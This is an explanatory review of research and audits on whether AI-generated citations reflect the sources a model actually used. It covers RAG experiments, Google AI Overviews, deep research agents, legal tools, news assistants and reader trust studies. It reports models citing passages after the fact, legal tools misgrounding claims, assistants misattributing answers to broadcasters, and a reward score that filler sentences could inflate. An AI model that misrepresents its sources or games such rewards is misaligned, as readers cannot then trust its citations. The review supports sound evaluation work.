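The third condition fails whenever the system finds the source only after writing. If the model has the documents from the start, the condition may or may not hold. The definition also does not specify how large the source's effect has to be. A model trained on thousands of pages about Berlin would probably give the same answer without document 1, even if the document made that answer slightly more likely.

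### The experiment behind "up to 57%"

Nobody can observe the third condition directly, so Wallat and colleagues tested one of its consequences. If a model cites a document because it used that document, adding irrelevant text elsewhere should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same.

Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered 1,444 questions that people had asked Google, using five Wikipedia passages for each. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from an answer, typically about four tokens long, added it to a document that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked the question again.

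For example, the model correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the *Rocky* films. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model gave the same answer but also cited that passage.

| Document with the added phrase | Tests | Phrase reappeared in the answer | Model cited the altered document for it |
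|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| Cited before for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% in the paper's abstract comes from the middle row. It is the share of altered documents that the model cited when it repeated the phrase, not a share of ordinary citations. Across all 702 tests, the figure is 39%. The abstract still reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, and later work repeats this. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for instance, gives 57% as a share of citations in current systems.

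The experiment shows that matching words can be enough for the model to cite a passage, but not where the answer came from. In the example, the model kept its two original citations and added the Nixon passage. It may have taken the name from one of the original documents and then cited every passage that contained it.

An added phrase can also turn a relevant document into weak evidence. A passage about *Rocky* that ends with "Carl Weathers" suggests an answer in a way that a speech by Nixon does not, which may be why the rates differ so much. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. In the group with the 57% rate, the model produced the original phrase in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the documents it originally cited. So most of the altered documents were not enough by themselves, but in most cases neither were the original ones. A test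 with no documents would have helped show how often the model could answer from memory.

### A repeat with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and added a control. They measured the effect of the added words as the difference in how often the model cited the passage with and without them.

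The researchers also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so the altered passage could be cited only in place of the original source. In one case, the model had cited an article about Heath Ledger for his role as the Joker. When the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead, though the Ledger article was still available.

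Among relevant passages that the model had not cited before, this happened in 14.0% of tests on the same kind of Google questions. The rates on three other datasets were 14.8%, 9.1% and 2.9%. All four rates are much lower than 57%, but the two experiments differ in model, citation format and way of counting. Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on Wikipedia-based questions. This again treats a rate measured under manipulation as a rate for ordinary answers. A citation that stays in place may still be post-rationalized, so neither experiment gives an upper or lower limit on the rate in normal use.

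The control matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited all of these somewhere in its answer before the change and 79% to 90% of them after it, so the added words did not cause the high citation rate.

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers. None was clearly better at citing the passage it used. The study could reliably detect differences of about seven percentage points, so it rules out a large improvement but not a small one. Rewarding correct answers apparently does not teach a model to cite the passage it used.

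### Removing sources and looking inside the model

A more direct test is to remove a source and see whether the answer changes. Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, distinguish between sources that support a statement and sources that contributed to it. Researchers often measure contribution by the change in the probability of the model's output when they remove part of its input. In its simplest form, the effect of document *a* on statement *s* is

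*P*(*s* | all documents) − *P*(*s* | all documents except *a*).

ContextCite (Cohen-Wang et al., 2024) is one such method. These methods could help with partly supported claims. If removing the asthma trial made "reduced attacks" much less likely but left "and hospital stays" as likely as before, the second phrase probably came from somewhere else.

Removing a page can also fail to reveal its influence. If two pages name Berlin as the capital, removing either one may change nothing, because the other remains. Removing both may also change nothing, because the model learned the fact in training. A page can influence an answer without supporting it. The page about nightlife, for example, might make "Berlin" more likely without stating that it is the capital. A removal test therefore has to be combined with a check of support, and it requires running the model several times for each answer.

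Changing a fact in the source avoids some of these problems. If document 1 named Bonn instead of Berlin, a model that relied on it should change its answer or stop citing it for Berlin. Wallat and colleagues proposed this test but did not run it, because a model might switch to its memory or another document, and detecting that would require a better understanding of the model's internal processes.

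van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, examined those processes in Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the same question twice, once with a document that answered it ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") and once with an irrelevant one. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more or less likely to begin a citation.

The values at the word "Uganda" in the question had a large effect, although the question was identical in both runs. These values seem to encode that the name also occurs in the document. The values at the answer, "Kampala", were not among the most important. This suggests that whether the model cites a source depends partly on matching names, a separate process from finding the answer. The evidence comes from one small model and simple single-fact questions, so it may not apply to long summaries by current models.

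### Does it matter how the system found the source?

One can object that none of this concerns the reader, who can confirm a supported claim on the cited page however the system found that page. People also look up references for things they already know. AIS has no requirements for how a text is produced, and Buchmann and Gurevych explicitly want models to cite relevant documents even for facts the models have memorized.

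A search for sources to support a claim already made is biased towards pages that agree with it. Suppose a model has already generated 1987 as the year the Bob Marley Museum opened. It can search until it finds a page with that year and ignore the pages that give 1986. The citation then shows that one page agrees, but it is no evidence that the system compared the sources. Wallat and colleagues add that if systems did use the documents they cite, readers could judge an answer partly by the credibility of its sources. They propose that a model either leave a claim from memory uncited or cite "model memory" as the source.

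Citation correctness is enough for a reader who opens the page and checks a single claim. Citation faithfulness matters more to someone who relies on the answer without opening every link, because good sources make the answer itself more trustworthy only if the model used them. Labelling claims as "model memory" would be honest, but it requires a model that can identify where its claims come from, and nobody has shown that current models can do this. Removing a correct citation because the model did not use the page would leave readers with less to check.

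### Right answers with incomplete citations

Sometimes the model answers correctly from the documents but cites only some of those it needed. Buchmann and Gurevych call this citation failure, as opposed to response failure, where the answer is wrong. Their example is a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. A model that gives the right date but cites only the second document leaves out the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

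One study tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and scored each model's citations only on the questions it answered correctly. When one document was enough, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. When the answer depended on a chain of two to four facts, GPT-5.2 did best, citing 87.0% of the necessary documents, while Llama 3.3 70B cited only 49.1%. Most models cited too few documents and tended to omit those supporting the earlier facts in the chain.

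The models often found the document that contained the words of the answer, which fits the idea that they match words. But most of them also did almost perfectly on yes-or-no questions, where the answer shares no distinctive words with the document. For questions with a chain of facts, citations were better when the model had probably seen the material in training, though Buchmann and Gurevych had expected them to be worse.

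One remedy combines the model's own citations with two other signals: how much attention the model paid to each document while writing, and how well a search program matched the document to the question and answer. This improved citation scores by at least 5% for each of six models, averaged over all datasets. The method needs access to the model's internal values and usually an extra pass through the text. It also selects a preset number of documents, which helps because most models cite too few. In ordinary use, a system would have to work out that number itself.

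### Rewarding good citations

Training can also reward a model for good citations. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, trained LLaMA-2-7B with separate rewards for correct answers, citation recall and citation precision. The model gained points for each sentence its citations supported and for each relevant citation, and lost points for unsupported sentences and irrelevant citations. It learned partly by generating several continuations and training on those with the highest scores.

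Averaged over all measures of answers and citations, the trained model beat the ChatGPT of the time by 4.0%, 0.9% and 10.6% on three datasets. Separate rewards also worked better than one overall score. But the same NLI model assigned the citation rewards during training and measured the results, so its errors may have inflated the gain. Such errors did inflate the gain when Gao and colleagues used ALCE's NLI model to choose among ChatGPT's answers.

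Newer rewards also penalize missing citations. In *DR Tulu* (2025), a system for writing research reports, an LLM judge scores cited claims with the same weights as TREC. An uncited claim gets 0 if the judge decides it needs a source and 1 if it does not. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) treats uncited claims the same way and averages the scores over all claims. This prevents a model from improving its score by deleting citations from factual claims. However, a transition or summary sentence that needs no source scores 1, so a model could raise its average citation score by adding more of them.

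### Checking and rewriting the draft

Developers can check the model's draft instead of retraining the model. Saxena and colleagues describe RARR, which adds a step to verify each claim, and CiteFix, which corrects citations in two steps.

Correcting only the citations leaves unsupported sentences in place, as Irankhah and colleagues found. Rewriting the sentences can introduce new errors, as it did in the system by Chen and colleagues. Both repairs need another check, which adds time and cost to every answer.

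### How much text to cite

An easier change is to cite longer passages. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues divided documents into numbered chunks of 1 to 32 sentences. Four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters received the complete document each time and cited the chunks by number. An LLM judge scored the resulting 60,976 statements.

Citations were usually best with chunks of four to eight sentences, about a paragraph. Among statements that cited similar amounts of text, citations at the best chunk length scored 2% to 97% higher than those at the shortest, with a median of 40%. Each model's answer correctness changed by only −2.3% to +4.4%.

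The largest gains from longer chunks probably exaggerate the benefit. In one comparison for Llama 3.3 70B, statements cited about ten separate sentences each when chunks were one sentence long, but only a single chunk when chunks were eight sentences long. A statement that draws on ten scattered sentences is probably harder to support. The scoring also favours long chunks, since it counts a chunk as relevant if any part of it is. But citation recall, which does not have this bias, also tended to peak at intermediate lengths, so at least some of the improvement is real.

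In a more practical test, the researchers chose the best length for each dataset using half of the questions and applied it to the other half. Citation scores improved by a smaller amount, 16% to 30% over single sentences. This required no retraining, but the developer has to know the type of task in advance.

Longer citations may be harder for readers to check because there is more text to search, but the study did not measure how long people take to check a claim. Short citations are not always easier. In some groups of statements, models limited to citing single sentences cited about nine sentences per statement, and only 30% to 39% of those were relevant. When the researchers checked 200 statements, they often had to read beyond citations of one or two sentences to judge a claim. With citations of 16 sentences or more, most of the work was finding the relevant part.

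## How often deployed AI systems go beyond their sources

Auditors measure how often AI answers go beyond their sources by collecting answers from live products and comparing them with the pages they cite. Those pages may have changed, be behind paywalls or block automated readers, so the measured rates depend partly on what the auditors could read.

### Google's AI Overviews

Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 Google searches that were trending in the United States, each in a new browser with no search history. Google displayed an AI Overview for 7,583 of them (13.7%). It did so for 64.7% of searches worded as questions and 9.5% of all others.

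A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the Overviews into claims and compared each one with the text of the cited pages. The researchers left out 92 Overviews that yielded no claims or cited only social media. The other 7,491 yielded 98,020 claims.

| Label | Meaning | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | The cited pages directly support the claim | 82,933 | 84.6% |
| Vague | They support it only in broader or less precise terms | 4,271 | 4.4% |
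| Ambiguous | They disagree with each other about it | 1,367 | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | They contradict it | 2,609 | 2.7% |
| Omitted | They do not mention it | 6,840 | 7.0% |

Xu and colleagues report that 11.0% of claims are unsupported, which is the sum of the last three labels. They count vague support as support, which is generous. The model's instructions give the example of a claim that the iPhone 16 has an improved camera system, with a source that mentions only "several hardware upgrades". The claim is labeled "vague", but the source does not support the part about the camera. Similarly, one Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the expected end of the 2026 Oscars. The cited pages gave that time only for the 2025 ceremony, along with an average length of three and a half hours.

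If vague support does not count, the rate rises to 15.4%. Under AIS, the rate would probably fall between the two figures, because AIS allows inference and the human annotators who checked the labels also used "vague" for claims that a reader can infer from the page.

### What lowers and raises the 11%

The model checked each claim against all the pages the Overview cited, typically eight, not just the link beside the claim. A claim passed if at least one page supported it and none contradicted it. A reader who opens only the nearest link will therefore fail to find support more often than the audit suggests.

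The model's errors may also make the rate too low. Two annotators checked 100 of its verdicts, 20 for each label, and after discussion disagreed with two, both of which overstated the support. One of these was a "clear" verdict, the label given to 85% of all claims. If 5% of all "clear" verdicts were wrong, more than 4,000 claims would have weaker support than reported, though some might only move down to "vague". A sample of 20 "clear" verdicts is too small to tell whether their error rate is closer to 1% or 15%.

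The rate is also too high because the researchers did not read pages on social media and video platforms, which made up 14.2% of the cited links. YouTube was the most frequently cited site. If only a video supported a claim, the model would have labelled the claim "omitted".

About 60% of the incorrect and omitted claims came from Overviews with at least one link to an unread page. Xu and colleagues estimate that if the unread pages supported all of these claims, the overall rate would fall to about 5.3%.

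That estimate is too generous because it also excuses claims that another cited page contradicts. Even if a video supported those claims, they would only be relabeled "ambiguous", which still counts as unsupported. Excusing only the omitted claims gives a minimum of about 6.7%.

Paywalls had little effect, since they hid part of the text on fewer than 1% of pages. Live information had more effect in some categories. In the climate category, only 48.2% of claims had support, largely because people were searching for the weather. The researchers often read the cited forecast hours or days after Google had generated the Overview, when the temperatures had changed. But this category contained only 128 Overviews, so it probably accounts for less than one percentage point of the 11.0%.

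### Credible sources and unsupported claims

The share of supported claims was highest for health (94.8%), politics (93.7%) and science (91.8%). The health figure comes from only 74 Overviews. Once the researchers removed searches for live information, the share was between 85.9% and 94.8% in every category except climate.

Xu and colleagues also rated the credibility of the cited websites from 0 to 1, using a combination of expert and public ratings. The sites cited in Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same page. However, source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the claims, since a model can add unsupported details whether it is summarizing a Reuters report or a blog post.

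Choosing better sources would therefore make the supported claims more reliable but might not reduce the number of unsupported ones. However, only 60.4% of the cited links had a credibility score, and each score rates a whole site or section rather than the cited page.

Trending searches are also an unusual sample, and about half of these were about sport. When the same search produced an Overview on two different days, the wording was identical in only 0.06% of cases. An audit can therefore estimate how often Overviews go wrong, but it can't show whether the one a reader sees tomorrow will be accurate.

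### Long research reports

A deep research agent runs many searches and writes a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models in this role. A program matched each sentence with the pages it cited and then checked three things:

- whether the link worked
- whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence
- whether the page supported the facts in the sentence

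An LLM judge decided the last two. A sentence failed the fact check if the page contradicted it, lacked the information or left the matter uncertain.

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and 81% to 96% of the linked pages were relevant. The share of facts that the pages supported was much lower, from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models did not always do better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, below both its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (68.9%). Developers have since replaced all of these models.

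The differences between models may be less certain than they look, because each model may have been tested on only 30 queries. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 queries, but the success rates they report are all multiples of one thirtieth. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, produced a cited report for 83.3% of queries, which is 25 out of 30 but does not match any whole number out of 130.

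The researchers also varied how many tool calls an agent could make. A tool call is one request to an outside program, such as a search engine. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
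| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Between the two extremes, the score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages at every setting. Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload. They suggest that a model with more pages to combine is more likely to mix up facts or credit them to the wrong source.

The scoring method may explain part of the fall. The judge compared each sentence with one cited page at a time, so if a sentence needs two pages to support it, both citations fail. In the invented asthma answer, both citations for the claim that the drug "comes as a tablet and was approved in 2021" would fail, though the two sources together support it. An agent that reads more pages probably writes more such sentences.

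The program also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it. It therefore counted an uncited claim as a failed citation whenever the cited page did not cover it, even if the citation was only for a later sentence. Judging each sentence against all its citations together, at every search limit, would show how much of the fall remains.

The judge's accuracy is also unclear. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand but do not report how often they agreed with it. The judge read only the first 5,000 characters of a page when assessing relevance, and the researchers do not say whether the fact check had the same limit. If it did, the judge would have missed any support further down the page.

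*Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of financial research reports written by AI agents, found a much lower rate, with 10% to 20% of claims that could not be verified from their citations. In one report, the agent wrote that the UK's competition authority had accepted commitments from Amazon and closed its investigation in February 2024. The cited government page confirmed both events but dated them to 3 November. Another report correctly described the software company Synopsys's $35 billion acquisition of Ansys, but cited a page that apparently never existed.

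The two studies used different agents, questions and ways of checking, so the gap between 10–20% here and 23–61% for the three large companies' models in the other study does not mean that agents are more careful about finance.

### Legal research tools

Lawyers need to know whether a cited case supports a statement and is still good law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial tools that retrieve legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. They wrote or collected 202 questions, publicly registered them before the test to avoid choosing questions based on the results, and graded the answers by hand.

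Their terms separate a missing citation from a misapplied one. Suppose someone asks whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage, and the tool correctly answers that it does:

- The answer is grounded if it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right.
- It is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about the rights of suspects in police custody.
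- It is ungrounded if it cites nothing.

Magesh and colleagues count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded. They treat a correct but ungrounded answer as incomplete, because it makes no false statement about a source. Ungrounded and misgrounded statements both lower citation recall.

The three legal research tools hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. Lexis+ AI's answers were correct and grounded 65% of the time, compared with 42% for Westlaw and about 20% for Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI's figure was low mainly because 62% of its answers were incomplete. It searched a smaller collection of practice guides, while the other two could search cases and statutes.

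These results date from spring 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version of its tool soon after the test, but they still show how a real source can fail to support a claim. Westlaw generated a claim that a court had recognized users' intellectual property rights in the online game *Second Life*. The court had only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land as being in force, citing the case in which the state's supreme court struck it down.

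A checker that compares the claim with one passage could easily accept the Missouri answer, because the judgment describes the law. A reader would find the error only by reading on to the court's decision. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", which could be true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

Westlaw also sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, a particularly risky kind of uncited claim. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool added citations after writing the answer and left out cases that Westlaw's database flagged as no longer good law. If so, this safeguard against citing bad sources made the claims most likely to be wrong harder to check. In one answer, the wording came from an overruled Missouri case that appeared only in the search results below the text, with no citation linking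 it to the claim.

The 17% to 33% figure combines false answers with correct answers that cite the wrong source, and the researchers judged grounding only when an answer was correct, so it is not a rate of unsupported claims. It also counts whole answers, and longer answers have more chances to include an error. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI.

### News answers

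The EBU and BBC study that produced the Orbán example used similarly broad categories. In late May and early June 2025, the participating broadcasters put 30 common questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers. The EBU reports that 45% had at least one significant issue and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant issue (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%).

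Gemini was responsible for much of the sourcing problem:

| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue (%) | Answers with a significant sourcing issue (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |

Without Gemini, the sourcing figure would be about 18%. An answer could receive this rating because it had no sources, because a source did not support a claim, or because it described its sources incorrectly. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to a Radio France programme. The programme was satire, and the link led to a video by *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information in the answer.

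Other faults were much smaller. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* includes an answer in which ChatGPT said the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience". According to the evaluator from the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, the source suggested that he lacked "preparation", which is a different criticism. ChatGPT also wrote that there had been only seven cases of bird flu "in the UK and Europe", when the number covered the UK alone.

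The questions probably made some sourcing errors more likely, because each began with a request to use a particular broadcaster's material, such as "Use DW sources where possible." An assistant that finds nothing relevant from that broadcaster may still attribute an answer to it. When the Georgian broadcaster GPB asked about Musk's gesture, Perplexity found no information on GPB's website and concluded that, according to the site, he had not made the salute. A user who asked the same question without naming a source might not have seen this error.

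The assistants showed signs of improvement. Among answers that the BBC evaluated, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in this one. The assistants also declined fewer questions (0.5%, down from 3%), but this alone cannot explain the lower error rate. The EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, which would help distinguish lasting improvements from differences between two rounds.

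### Medical answers

In an early 2024 study, Wu and colleagues checked medical answers with an automated method called SourceCheckup. They found that nearly half of the answers GPT-4 wrote with web search contained at least one unsupported statement.

Xu and colleagues appear to cite this study's rate for whole answers as a rate for individual statements. They say a 2025 evaluation, apparently the published version of the study, found that 50% to 90% of "response statements" lacked full support. That range fits whole answers much better. If half of all statements had lacked support, very few answers with several statements could have been fully supported, yet about half of GPT-4's were.

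### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Someone who put these results in order might conclude that Google's Overviews are the most reliable, with 11% unsupported, followed by legal tools and news assistants, with research agents last. But the Google data alone can give very different rates, depending on what counts as a failure:

| What counts as a failure | Number | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that the cited pages contradict | 2,609 of 98,020 claims | 2.7% |
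| A claim that they contradict or do not mention | 9,449 of 98,020 claims | 9.6% |
| Also a claim on which they disagree | 10,816 of 98,020 claims | 11.0% |
| Also a claim that they support only vaguely | 15,087 of 98,020 claims | 15.4% |
| An Overview with at least one claim that fails under the 11.0% rule | 4,350 of 7,491 Overviews | 58.1% |
| An Overview in which fewer than half of the claims pass that rule | 205 of 7,491 Overviews | 2.7% |

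Every row describes the same system and the same answers, so a journalist could accurately report either that Google's pages contradict fewer than 3% of its claims or that most of its Overviews contain an unsupported claim.

The share of answers that contain an unsupported claim depends on how the errors are distributed, as well as on the error rate per claim. An average Overview contained 13 claims. If each had an independent 89% chance of being supported, only about 22% of Overviews would have no unsupported claims. The actual share was 41.9%, because the errors clustered in some Overviews.

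About 5% of the claims in Google's health Overviews lacked support, while Wu and colleagues found that nearly 50% of GPT-4's answers were not fully supported. The first figure counts claims and the second counts whole answers. With 13 claims per Overview and independent errors, a 5% rate would leave about half of the Overviews with at least one unsupported claim. Clustered errors would lower that share, so Google's Overviews may still have been better, though by much less than a comparison of 5% with 50% suggests.

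The amount of text the judge reads also affects the results. A claim in a Google Overview could be supported by any page the Overview cited, while Onweller and colleagues judged each citation alone. In the study of clinical guidelines by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, letting the judge read beyond the quotes more than doubled the share of Claude Opus 5's claims judged fully supported. That difference is larger than most of the gaps between systems in these audits.

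The studies also asked different kinds of questions, and the choice of questions can make the same assistant look good or bad. Half of the Google searches were about sport, where a score or a date is usually easy to find. The legal questions included disputes on which courts had disagreed. In the news study, even excluding sourcing issues, 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup.

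Comparisons within one audit are safer than comparisons between audits. In mid-2025, Gemini and Perplexity answered the same questions under the same rules, so their results can be compared directly, and Gemini's sourcing was clearly worse. A similar comparison of Google's Overviews with a research agent would require giving both the same questions, splitting their answers in the same way and having one judge read the same amount of each source.

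### Comparison with human writers

Human summaries also contain unsupported claims, but their error rates depend just as much on how they are measured. The high rates for journalists at the BBC, CNN and the Daily Mail come from comparing their sentences with the article text alone, although the journalists could draw on other information.

It is fairer to compare people and models on the same source and the same task. Peters and Chin-Yee came close to this with the medical articles in their study. The models drew broad conclusions from these articles far more often than the experts at NEJM Journal Watch did. Those experts are a demanding standard because they summarize research for other doctors. The models date from early 2025 or before.

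The audits of Google, the legal tools and the news assistants did not include human answers to the same questions, with citations graded by the same rules. They can therefore show that a system goes beyond its sources, but not whether a person doing the same job would do so less often.

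## What readers do with citations

A reader can catch a claim that goes beyond its source only by opening the cited page, finding the relevant passage and comparing it with the whole sentence in the summary. Auditors do this systematically, but most readers never open the page.

### How often people open a cited page

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best figures on clicking. In March 2025, 900 US adults let an app record their browsing. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 (18%) produced an AI summary. The typical summary was 67 words long, and 88% of the summaries cited at least three sources. The table shows what people did next, as a percentage of visits to each kind of results page.

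| Next step | Page with an AI summary | Page without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked a link in the summary | 1 | – |
| Clicked an ordinary search result | 8 | 15 |
| Ended the browsing session | 26 | 16 |

The 1% is approximate. Pew reran the searches in April to see which links each summary contained, and recorded no more than three per summary, so it missed clicks on a fourth link or on one that Google had since replaced. But it also credited the summary with every click on a page that appeared in both the summary and the ordinary results. Some people may also have clicked to read more rather than to check a claim.

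Google shows the summaries mainly for questions and long searches, where people may click at a different rate anyway, so the drop from 15% to 8% does not prove that the summaries discourage clicking. A randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen provides stronger evidence. According to Xu and colleagues, it found that AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% and increased searches without any click by 33%, while users were no more satisfied.

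People check citations more often when a researcher has asked them to judge an answer, but still not often. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated how much they trusted the answers. Citations appeared as numbers, and hovering over a number with the mouse revealed the web address. People hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them (9.8%), and 58% of those who saw citations never did so.

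Readers can sometimes tell from a web address that a source is irrelevant, but not whether it supports the sentence. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) therefore counts hovering over a citation as light inspection and clicking on it as deep verification.

### Freer wording takes longer to check

Once a reader has opened the source, the difficulty of checking depends partly on how far the sentence departs from the original wording. Worledge and colleagues measured this with 480 questions of four kinds:

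- ordinary Google searches
- similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader
- questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages
- requests for medical advice

Seven systems answered them.

| System | How it produced the answer | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extract | Listed passages from the sources | not reported |
| Quotation | GPT-4 joined word-for-word quotes from the passages | 1.19 |
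| Paraphrase | GPT-4 reworded the quotation answer | 1.33 |
| Entailed text | GPT-4 made the quotation answer more concise | 1.90 |
| Abstractive text | GPT-4 added information to the quotation answer | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | GPT-4 answered from memory, and a Google tool then found citations | 3.14 |
| Gemini | Google's own product, in August and September 2024 | 1.00 |

The researchers used a screening test to recruit 31 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on a three-point scale, without seeing its citations. The researchers also timed them as they judged whether the citations for a sentence supported all of it. To allow for differences in reading speed, the researchers divided each person's times by that person's average for quotation answers. Nobody checked citations for two versions of an answer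 to the same question, since familiarity with the sources would have made the second check faster.

Freer answers seemed more useful but were harder to check. Perceived usefulness was about 200% higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for the extracts, but only 43.4% of its sentences were fully supported, less than half the share for the extracts. Its sentences also took about three times as long to check as quotations. Even paraphrasing, which should keep the information the same, increased checking time by more than 40%. Gemini's answers seemed about as useful as entailed text, but their citations fully supported only 15.0% of the sentences.

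The 200% rise needs some caution. On a scale from 1 to 3, it would mean that raters gave every extract a 1 and every freer answer a 3. The researchers presumably rescaled the ratings first, in which case the percentage depends on where they set zero.

The best amount of rewriting depended on the question. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quotation answer gave four quotes about the films and their directors and left the reader to compare them, while the entailed answer began with "No" and named one Argentine and one British director. For a question about how often to test blood sugar, the quotation answer strung together nine quotes, including instructions for pricking a finger. For both kinds of question, condensing the answers made them more useful, but paraphrasing did not. Explanations for a third-grader improved with each step of rewriting,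 because simpler words were part of the request.

Worledge and colleagues recommend staying close to the source when the stakes are high and readers need to check often. But simplification can easily go too far, as one of their own examples of entailed text shows. An answer about the Episcopal Church ends with "They work together to make sure everyone agrees" and cites a quote about the church's emphasis on shared authority, but people can share authority without all agreeing.

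### What the method limits

Five of the seven systems drew on the same quotes, so search quality does not explain the differences between them. However, GPT-4 wrote the paraphrased, entailed and abstractive versions without seeing the original passages again. For the abstractive version, it was prompted to add information, but the next step could cite only quotes from the quotation answer, so the additions were almost certain to lack support. A system that searched for new pages to support its additions might have done much better.

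The largest effects also involve the two systems that did not use this procedure. GPT-4 with Vertex had nearly three times as many citations per cited sentence as the quotation answers, which could explain much of why checking took three times as long. But the number of citations can't be the only cause, since Gemini had one per cited sentence and still took longer to check than any version built from the quotes. Unsupported sentences may take longer to check because a reader can stop after finding support but has to keep searching before concluding there is none.

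Most readers would probably take longer than the annotators, who were trained and had citations to particular quotes instead of whole web pages. The experiment measured how long the annotators took to reach a verdict but not how often they were right, so it doesn't show how many partly supported sentences a reader would accept by mistake.

### Whether a citation raises trust

Readers may trust an answer more when it cites a source, even if they do not open the source. Ding and colleagues showed each participant answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that Google had found for the answer, while others saw random links from other people's questions. On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one citation and five was not significant.

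The paper reports that citations raised trust even when they were random, but the evidence for this is weak. In its main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random ones scored 0.27 points lower. Random citations therefore scored only about 0.13 points higher than no citations, a difference that could easily be chance. The analysis also treats ten ratings by the same person as if they came from ten people, which makes every difference look more certain than it is.

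Even the 0.27-point penalty for random citations is hard to explain. Readers who did not hover over a citation saw the same kind of number whether the link was relevant or random. The few who checked a random link rated those answers 7.55 on average, which is not low enough to pull the overall average down by that much. The people who saw random links may have asked different questions or given lower ratings in general.

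*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides better evidence. The experiment, run in spring 2024, used a sample of 4,927 people that matched the US adult population in age, gender and ethnicity. All of them read the same nine answers, taken from an early version of Google's AI Overviews, on subjects such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. One group of 785 people saw the answers with clickable references, and another of 814 saw them without.

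References significantly increased both trust in the answers and willingness to share them, and whether the references were all valid made no significant difference. To make the invalid version, the researchers replaced one reference in seven of the nine answers with a broken, irrelevant or invented one. A reader could discover this only by trying that reference. The experiment therefore shows that people overlook one bad reference, but it does not show whether they would trust an answer whose references were all bad.

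The other two answers needed no such change, because Google's original references for them were already invalid. References still significantly raised trust in one of these answers, which was about inflation. The increase was significant for only three of the nine questions. It was larger among people without a college degree and among those who did not work in technology.

References also encouraged some checking. People who saw them clicked more and spent longer on the answers than people who saw none. But across all the AI groups, people who trusted the answers more spent less time on them.

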